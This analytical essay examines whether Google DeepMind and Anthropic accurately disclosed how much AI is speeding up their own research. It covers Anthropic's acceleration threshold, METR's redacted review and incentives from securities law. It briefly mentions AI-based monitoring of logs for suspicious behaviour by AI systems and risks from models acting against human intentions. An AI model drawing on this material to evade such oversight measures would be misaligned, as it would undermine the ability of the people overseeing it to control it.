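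An even more ordinary cause of the faster releases could be *distillation*, a common way to make a smaller model by training it on a larger one's outputs. Kavukcuoglu and three colleagues discussed the method in May, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. If Google distilled some of the later Gemini 4 models from Argon, one AI system did help to create others, but Google could release four models in five weeks without its research going any faster. No public evidence shows whether Kavukcuoglu had this in mind. He could clear up most of the confusion by estimating how much later each model would have arrived without AI's help.

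The difference in audience may also matter. Regulators and safety researchers read safety reports, and admitting a large acceleration there would create difficulties for the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats AI that is good at AI research as something that could make several other risks worse. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it would review the safety case (a detailed argument that the company has made the risks manageable) once a model reached a critical level of ability at AI research, both before a public launch and for large internal deployments. A finding of "no significant acceleration" makes such a review look less necessary. Readers of the Financial Times, however, include shareholders and potential recruits, who might welcome news of a large acceleration.

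These incentives could have led someone to distort the truth, but they don't prove that anyone did. Both statements were public, and Google must have known that reporters would compare them. Better evidence would be a draft of the safety report with a higher estimate, or a private briefing in which Kavukcuoglu gave staff a different account. Outsiders could also check whether Alphabet repeats the claim about self-improvement in its securities filings, where lawyers review the wording and a false statement is more likely to bring a lawsuit.

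Google may also have changed its mind, though 47 days is a short time to do so, and its executives were talking about self-improvement well before October. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" at a conference in August. Sekhon was describing what would have to happen for the industry's spending to pay off, not what had already happened. If Google did revise its view in the autumn, dated internal assessments would show the change, and its next safety report should drop or weaken the October finding.

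The most likely explanation seems to be that the two documents describe different things. This explanation doesn't require deception or a sudden change inside Google, and it fits the rest of what Kavukcuoglu said. The audience may still have influenced what each document described.

### Whether a steady line can hide AI's help

A straight line shows that the pace of progress has not changed, but AI may still have contributed by making up for something else that got worse.

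Kwa's rule of thumb gives an idea of the size of this effect. If AI doubled researcher uplift at Google and nothing else changed, research would go 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But computing power has the remaining weight of 0.45, so if researchers had only 43% of the chips that the old trend would have given them, the two effects would cancel:

2^0.55 × 0.43^0.45 ≈ 1.

If a quarter of the researchers had also left, 61% of the expected chips would be enough to keep the index on its previous trend.

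Google may have had problems of both kinds. SemiAnalysis blamed DeepMind's decline on the loss of many people who worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on poor allocation of computing power. It also thought Google's cloud business had beaten the Gemini team in competing for chips. But SemiAnalysis had put DeepMind's chances of recovery at zero three months before it did recover, so its view of conditions there may have been too bleak. Google's own explanation for Argon's score also suggests that this model, at least, had more computing power.

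Progress may also have become harder. Suppose that, with the same effort, each year of research brings only 0.8 times the gain of the year before. To keep the index rising in a straight line, the company would have to make its research 1.25 times as productive each year as the year before, or nearly twice as productive after three years. In the past, companies kept up by adding chips and staff. If AI now supplies much of the increase, the index would rise more slowly without it, so Google could truthfully report no acceleration even as Kavukcuoglu called AI a major factor, and he would be right too.

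However, anyone who believes that AI is transforming research can use this argument to explain away a steady index by supposing that something else slowed down. To make the argument testable, Google would have to publish the number of chips and researchers behind each point on its index, so that outsiders could estimate how fast progress should have been without AI. Google could also have some teams work without AI agents for a few months, although METR's experience suggests that many researchers would refuse.

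The steady line is still informative for a safety decision, because on Google's measure AI was not advancing faster than before. But relying on it is dangerous because the problems holding research back might disappear. In the example with 43% of the expected chips, restoring the missing chips would make research 1.46 times as fast almost at once, even if AI did not improve.

### Whether a rich parent removes the motive

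DeepMind has less need than a start-up to impress outside investors because Alphabet funds it. Unlike the firm in Gigler's model, DeepMind has no shares of its own to sell.

But Alphabet has shareholders, and they were nervous. It planned to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026, and according to Morris its market value fell by half a trillion dollars in one day in October after investors voiced doubts about the plan. A statement that recovered 1% of that loss would be worth $5 billion, more than Recursive's valuation. Sekhon's remark shows that at least one senior DeepMind executive connected self-improvement with the spending. If self-improvement has to work for the spending to make sense, signs that it is working are valuable to Alphabet.

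DeepMind also has to compete for Google's scarce AI chips. Kavukcuoglu, who is both DeepMind's head and Google's chief AI architect, helps to settle disputes over them. If AI speeds up AI research, a chip that goes to researchers today brings benefits for years, which is an argument for giving them more chips than the cloud business gets. Exaggeration probably works less well on Alphabet's managers than on the public, because the managers can ask to see the experiments.

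A rich parent company therefore removes the pressure of the next funding round but leaves most of the other motives. Alphabet's shares trade every day, so a confident interview can help the share price at any time, whereas a start-up's claims matter most when it is raising money. Vague optimism also carries little legal risk. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that early signs of demand for the new models were very strong but declined to give user numbers or market share. He also gave no number for his claim about self-improvement.

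## Anthropic's twofold threshold in its August report and its share prospectus

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress, its *acceleration threshold*, as a warning sign. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Both statements may have been honest, but an outsider can judge that only by examining what the threshold measures and what Anthropic knew in the summer.

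### How the policy defines a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, allows for two ways of reaching the threshold. AI could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. Or progress could speed up dramatically while people still do much of the work. A speed-up of this kind counts if it meets two conditions:

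- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected, and also at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research, and not to extra staff, chips or general productivity, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

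Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because AI progress multiplies from year to year, the yearly gain has to be squared. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall, so the doubled rate is 81-fold (9²). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in the year. That is three years' worth of tripling (3³), so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

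The comparison with the fastest earlier rate makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a company's capabilities index usually rose by 10 points a year, but by 11 during its best three generations, and now rises by 21. Its pace is 2.1 times the usual one but only 1.9 times the best, so it has not reached the twofold threshold. People who agree about the present pace can therefore disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. The standard for attributing the faster pace to AI is much lower, since Anthropic need only find it plausible that AI was responsible.

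### What crossing the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. Before February 2026, the company's policy was to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

For this stage, Anthropic now plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security problems, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published rules for its models. It also plans to fund ambitious security research and examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It will publish its progress in its risk reports, which it issues every three to six months.

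Outside review is compulsory only when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The company's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or the trust that appoints most of the board decides whether the cuts go that far. The reviewer then receives a nearly complete copy and has 30 days to comment publicly.

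The most awkward duty may be disclosure. Anthropic's policy also recommends tougher standards for the whole industry, and the company must discuss in its risk reports whether it meets the ones that apply. Above the acceleration threshold, a company should be able to argue that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. It would also probably need the security level that the think tank RAND calls SL4, which is roughly enough to stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic has said in advance that it can't promise to meet these standards alone, but critics and regulators could still quote any admission that it falls short.

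So crossing the threshold places moderate formal obligations on the company, and much of the practical harm is probably bad publicity. A company has less reason to hide a speed-up that triggers logging and reviews than one that would force it to stop work.

### The public report and the private one

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 30-day gap is the longest the company's policy permits. The 186-page report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, because the best tests had become too easy for the models.

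In the public version, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this as early signs of acceleration. According to The Next Web, most other coverage led instead with Anthropic's increased estimate of the danger from models acting against human intentions. Hardly anyone therefore had reason to ask how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it was.

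METR did know, because Anthropic had given it the private version, whose central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower than that estimate, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

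The quotations and the 1.97 come from Brinsa's second-hand account, but METR's overall verdict comes from its own review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the "early warning threshold". METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the danger but doubted its position on the threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small.

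The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2. A year's progress at the old pace would take about 185 days at 1.97 times the speed and 182.5 days at twice the speed. No available measure of research acceleration is accurate enough to distinguish the two.

The public wording also used a slightly different baseline from the policy. As Benzinga reported it, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the work would go without AI, while the policy's threshold compares progress with its earlier pace. Suppose progress has risen from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 points. Without AI the company would now make 12 points a year, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (20/12). The company could truthfully write that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its pace had doubled and AI was the main reason.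 A reader who knew the policy only from headlines would wrongly conclude that the company was well short of the threshold.

### What a sceptical reader could have worked out

Grossman's seller of apples always states the highest true minimum, and a company that wants to look slow should likewise state the lowest true maximum. With a speed-up of 1.5, it would write "less than 1.6" rather than "less than 2". A sceptical reader who assumed that Anthropic wanted to look slow should therefore have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as "almost 2", and would have been right about the private estimate.

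But the argument is weaker here than it is for apples. Anthropic's policy already required its report to address the twofold threshold, so a company whose figure was 1.5 might have used the same words. The phrase was a natural choice, and readers could imagine almost any figure between 1 and 2.

Some well-informed people did imagine much lower figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt may have formed that view before August. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a later card for a smaller model. If all these figures measured the same thing, readers could combine the August and September statements to place the speed-up between 1.5 and 2.

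### Why estimates settle just below a line

Near a threshold, a small change in an estimate can have large consequences. A company whose estimate is 2.02 can avoid a public admission by lowering it by 0.05, while a company at 1.5 gains nothing from the same change. Economists see this effect in tax records, where unusually many people report earning just less than the income at which the tax bill jumps.

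Bias can affect the result without anyone inventing a figure. Suppose that three defensible methods put the speed-up at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2. The average is 2.03, which is above the twofold threshold. If the analysts look harder for flaws in the highest estimate, they will probably find some, since every method has flaws. Dropping that estimate lowers the average to 1.95. The analysts may sincerely believe that they have removed a bad estimate. An outsider could detect the bias only by checking whether they had examined the lowest estimate equally hard.

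A company can slant its wording even when it reports its figure accurately. Suppose Anthropic had put the chance that it was already above the twofold threshold at 40%. Its best guess would then have been "not yet", but a reader told only that would not know how close the judgement was. The chance matters more than the best guess when deciding on precautions. If going without needed precautions would do five times as much harm as taking them, they are worth taking whenever the chance that they are needed is above 20%.

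A single estimate of 1.97 does not prove such bias, since an honest estimate could also fall just below two. METR calculated this one from a single indicator, and Anthropic had not put it forward publicly. Clustering is visible in tax records because they contain millions of returns, but Anthropic had published only two risk reports by August, too few to show a similar pattern.

### What the word "expect" adds

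Anthropic's definition counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so there is less advantage in staying just below the threshold. Suppose progress now runs at 1.97 times the old pace and the factor has been rising by 0.05 a month. The company will not observe a doubling for another 18 days, but it already expects one. Understating the current figure as 1.90 would not help, because the company would still expect to reach 2 within two months. To stay below the threshold, it would have to argue that the rise was about to stop.

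By that reasoning, Anthropic may have met its own definition in August. It estimated the speed-up at just under twofold, and it was building better models that would presumably help more. In its defence, it thought the estimate was probably too high, and a few good months can be mistaken for a trend. On 6 November, Cotra wrote about METR's evidence from the autumn and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed".

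However, Anthropic's definition does not state how soon an expected doubling has to arrive. A company could claim to meet the test, or argue that it does not yet meet it, whether it expects a doubling next month or in five years. Anthropic therefore has to choose a time frame each time it applies the definition, and it can choose one that suits it.

Expectations are also harder to audit than test scores, but there can be written records of them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR listed forecasts of a future model's results among the internal material it received. If forecasts from July already put the company above the twofold threshold, it would be hard to explain why Anthropic, in August, did not expect a doubling. If the forecasts passed the threshold only in October, the change in its public position would look like an ordinary response to new information.

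### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. A week later it filed an amendment with its third-quarter results and new wording in the list of risks to the business. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the threshold.

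*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) summarises two qualifications in the same amendment. Anthropic had not concluded that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. It also had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

In a further amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

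| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | The period covered by the August risk report ends |
| 12 August | METR's access to internal data begins |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its draft prospectus |
| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its separate assessment |
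| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold |
| 17 November | Anthropic files a third amendment |
| 19 November | The shares begin trading |

Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, according to the Associated Press. They had only nine days between learning that Anthropic had met its threshold and paying for the shares.

### Three explanations for the change

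The least flattering explanation is that Anthropic deliberately worded its August report to stay below the twofold threshold, and stopped when it no longer could. The private report gives this some support, because Anthropic knew it might already be above 2 and left that doubt out of the sentence most people would read. The omission made the company look further from its own threshold, as a company worried about regulators would want.

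But Anthropic's conduct would be strange if it meant to deceive. METR's access began two days before the report came out, so Anthropic knew that outsiders were about to examine the evidence. It gave METR the private version and could have redacted any non-public information from METR's review, but it evidently let through both the 1.97 figure and the sentence about exceeding 2. Its policy also requires it to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could have complained. And in September, as Brinsa notes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building its successors as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down.

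A kinder explanation is that Anthropic was unsure and understated its uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, gave roughly this account after METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The private report suggests that the company thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was more likely to be true. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

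New evidence probably accounts for part of the later change as well. The August report covered only the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic trained and used further models before November. According to Mowshowitz, including the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Between the two statements, an honest company's estimate would therefore have moved closer to the twofold threshold.

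The legal explanation is that Anthropic had to be franker in the prospectus than in its safety report. A company that sells shares this way can be liable for a material error or omission in its registration statement even if nobody meant to mislead, whereas a claim under Rule 10b-5 requires proof of intent or recklessness. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost the buyers about $8 billion. If Anthropic had said nothing and then announced a dramatic acceleration in December, followed by costly new restrictions, shareholders could have argued that it had hidden a known risk.

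The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic added the new wording three days before METR published, and it must have read METR's text before publication to redact it. By 2 November the company very probably knew METR was about to say publicly that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July. A prospectus that ignored the subject would have looked evasive within days, whatever the law required. The approaching publication and the threat of lawsuits each gave Anthropic a reason to add the wording, so nobody outside the company can tell which had more effect.

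The admission was also partly in Anthropic's interest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the October prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve it. Investors who accept that plan want to hear that progress is accelerating. In a list of risks, the statement could both protect Anthropic from lawsuits and advertise its technology. In the August report, the same news would mostly have raised questions about safety.

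The most likely account combines these explanations. Anthropic seems to have had an honest estimate close to 2 and to have described it publicly in the way that raised the fewest questions. It seems to have become more precise once its evidence was stronger and both METR and the securities laws made vagueness riskier. This is a milder fault than hiding a known result, but it still left readers in August less well informed than the company.

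Anthropic based its November announcement on expectation, which conveniently avoided contradicting what it had written in August, because the company still had not claimed to observe a doubling. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports on models that cross the threshold. If only future models are expected to cross it, the company could argue that the rule does not yet apply, though no public evidence suggests that it plans to do so. Its next risk report is due by the middle of February 2027, and the policy requires the report to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the accompanying standards.

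## The redacted METR assessment and secrecy about research methods

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research more closely than any outsider had before. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was the main reason. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may well be true, since AI companies have methods that rivals would want to copy, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

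### Eleven weeks inside the company

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent the eleven weeks to 29 October at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's own list of the data it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measures from both main stages of training, *pretraining* (in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning. METR also saw how much computing power each stage used, how unreleased models scored on benchmarks, and what Anthropic forecast for a future model.

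METR could use the date when most employees got access to each unreleased model. Brinsa considers this date one of the most useful facts in the assessment because it marks the start of internal deployment.

METR's access was limited. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

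In the interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

### How the choice of analysis moves the estimate

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

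| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, takes the recent trend on METR's graph to be 29 points a year. The earlier pace must then have been about 15 points a year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the decisions METR had to make about how to build the index and which models to include, and those matter more.

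The widest range comes from assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is spread. Nobody knows whether ten points at the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points lower down. If the index exaggerates distances at the top and the last year's 29 points should be 17, the recent pace is only 1.1 times the earlier one. If the index understates them and the 29 points should be 43, the ratio is 2.9. METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's newest models also pass most of its benchmarks, which adds to the uncertainty.

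The ratio also depends on the earlier period. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025 and its normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.45.

It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single leap. Anthropic's public models alone could fit a leap when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that less likely because they continue the steeper line. But dprkay finds that a leap followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

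Bot Mutiny gives at least two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them could hide some of Anthropic's real improvement.

The timing of reasoning models suggests a third explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score from any company began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Nearly all of METR's earlier period came after that, so a comparison across all developers starts from an already fast pace. nostalgebraist, who traces that acceleration to OpenAI's models, points out that Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Nobody credits AI agents with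 OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's might also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted a year later.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, however, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, a subjective estimate it calls substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. METR had the records to check that.

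These uncertainties compound. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI's effect is about 1.7, as in the earlier example. If the pace actually rose by a factor of 1.4 and AI supplied half of the increase, its effect is only about 1.17. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate of 1.15 to 1.2 for AI's effect on overall progress. An outsider who sees only the public figures could reasonably believe either the higher or the lower figure. METR settled on the higher end partly because of evidence it was not allowed to show.

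### What Anthropic took out

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It could discuss the index, the staff's informal polls and the gist of the interviews. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting the same performance from less computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

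The missing evidence concerns the weakest parts of the public case. Estimates of algorithmic progress might show whether Anthropic's gains came from one new technique, as nostalgebraist suspects, or from many small improvements, as one would expect if AI were helping everywhere. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see how it reached that conclusion. Full publication might not have settled the argument, though. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

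Cuts on this scale were new for METR. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, who answered readers' questions for METR, said these omissions had not affected its conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific cuts for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the cuts without endorsing it.

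McCandlish, replying for Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Which methods are worth hiding

The most valuable secrets are probably training recipes: what data to use, in what order, and how to reward a model during reinforcement learning. It takes many failed experiments to find a recipe that a rival could then copy with very few. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model showed that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. A rival could use that finding the next day without repeating the hundreds of training runs behind it.

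Gains in efficiency are easier to value. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a method that does the same work with 20% less computing saves it $2 billion a year, and would save a competitor of the same size as much. A company may also have reason to protect how it splits a project among AI agents, checks their results and stops them from building on one another's mistakes. Much of this exists as written instructions and ordinary software, which are far easier to copy than a data centre.

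Frontier companies were withholding details of their research methods well before they had any AI-driven speedup to report. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data, training method or computing power, citing competition and safety. That year Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. Anthropic was therefore already giving its reason for the cuts in METR's report before it made them.

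### How methods get out

AI companies used to learn about each other's research methods mainly through published papers. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Trade-secret law forbids staff to take documents to a new employer, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave still remember which ideas failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months of work. Mirendil's business plan depends on that kind of experience.

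A third route is distillation, which works even on a model that a competitor can use but not inspect. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of similar ability and published how it had trained it. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. But DeepSeek may have learned at least as much from OpenAI's announcement, which showed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and that its results kept improving with more computing power.

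This blurs the distinction between results and methods, because rivals learn from a result where to look. It also suggests that most secrets last months rather than years, so a company's reason for withholding information should weaken as the information ages.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Current and former staff said the company had become reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. DeepMind replied that it still supported its teams in publishing and contributing to the wider field.

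The same review process can protect both DeepMind's innovations and Gemini's reputation. An unflattering comparison with another company's model gives rivals little that they could not measure themselves, so withholding it does little to protect innovations. A researcher inside DeepMind might know which of the two reasons had stopped a paper, but outside readers would probably never learn that the paper existed.

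DeepMind has kept publishing since then. A month after the newspaper's report, it described AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs. AlphaEvolve had sped up one important part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It had also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which Google had used for more than a year before announcing it. Google explained the general design but did not release the code, and within weeks outside programmers had built an open-source imitation.

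AlphaEvolve was direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research, and Google gave precise figures for the effect, which were small. But anyone judging Google's progress from its publications in early 2025 would have been a year out of date. A six-month delay also matters more as research gets faster, because at twice the old pace it covers what used to be a year's progress.

### How secrecy misleads outsiders

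On 4 December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

Outsiders usually estimate a company's algorithmic progress by subtracting the part of its total progress that more computing power explains. If they overestimate the company's compute, they will therefore underestimate how fast its research is moving. Suppose that building a company's new model with last year's methods would have taken 30 times the compute it used last year. If outsiders think the company used 10 times as much compute as last year, they will conclude that its methods became 3 times as efficient. If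 it really used only twice as much, its methods became 15 times as efficient. Outsiders would have attributed to computing power an improvement that came mostly from research, and would have had little reason to ask whether AI was helping with that research.

If outsiders overestimated the compute of both models by the same factor, they would still get the growth right. They would overestimate the growth if their error were larger for the later model, for example because they extended an old trend after a company had stopped following it. A company can cause this error without making any false statement, by letting the public guess.

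Kaplan's account also benefits Anthropic in some ways, because a newly listed company gains from looking efficient, and secrecy about algorithms looks more reasonable if algorithms matter most. Kaplan gave an upper limit for most models, not a figure for each. But the account is consistent with the finding by METR, which had seen the underlying records, that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments even if the final training run is smaller than outsiders thought.

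### Publishing results without methods

The same post shows that a company can reveal something important about its progress without explaining how it achieved it. Anthropic's curve for *pretraining loss*, another way of expressing perplexity, does not contain the data, the design or the training recipe. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November, he proposed that companies adopt common limits based on such measures and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

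METR's data included measures of pretraining, so the loss curve may have been among the evidence that Anthropic cut a month earlier. If it was, the information was still nearly as useful to competitors, but OpenAI had since published first. A company loses less by publishing a measure when its rivals publish theirs, which is one argument for requiring all of them to publish together.

Anthropic could probably have released some of the other missing evidence in a less revealing form. The table gives possible versions. Only Anthropic and METR know exactly what Anthropic removed, so what rivals might learn from each item is an inference.

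| Missing evidence | What a rival might learn | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate measures | Which parts of training are improving fastest | One combined figure, relative to Anthropic's own past |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | How much efficiency there is still to find | A broad range, published after six months |
| Details of bottlenecks | Which problems Anthropic has already solved | An evaluator's odds that any of them will slow research within a year |
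| Forecasts | How strong the next model will be, and when it will arrive | A sealed forecast, opened after the model's release |

Sealing a forecast is technically easy. A company can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document, and release the document later. Anyone can then recompute the code to check that the company has not changed the document. This would stop Anthropic from rewriting its expectations afterwards, though the public would not learn them until the release.

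These versions would still help competitors somewhat, because even a broad range for algorithmic progress shows whether large gains are left to find, much as OpenAI's first reasoning model did. But they would help competitors less than a recipe would, and the public would have learned more than it did.

### A real secret or a convenient one

An outsider can test a trade-secret claim by asking whether a competitor could use the missing information. One example is how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose this division and have an independent auditor verify it. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. A rival could learn something about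 the company's priorities from these percentages, but not how to train a better model. The trade-secret reason is therefore weaker for the check that Anthropic dropped than for its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic may have had a practical reason for dropping the check, and METR had not reached any conclusion by then.

If a company keeps its evidence secret only because of competitors, it should be willing to show that evidence to people who don't compete with it. Anthropic did show METR the evidence, which counts in its favour. The journalist Kelsey Piper wanted Congress to subpoena the company for the material. Mowshowitz supported the idea, but accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all.

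On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic refused on 4 December, the day it published its loss curve. Replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share such sensitive information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

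The letter gave one general reason for all the cuts rather than explaining each one. We would expect this from a company protecting real secrets that it can't describe, but also from one that would struggle to justify some of its cuts. Byrne (2026), in a reply also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day that material kept from the public could still be shown to Parliament in confidence.

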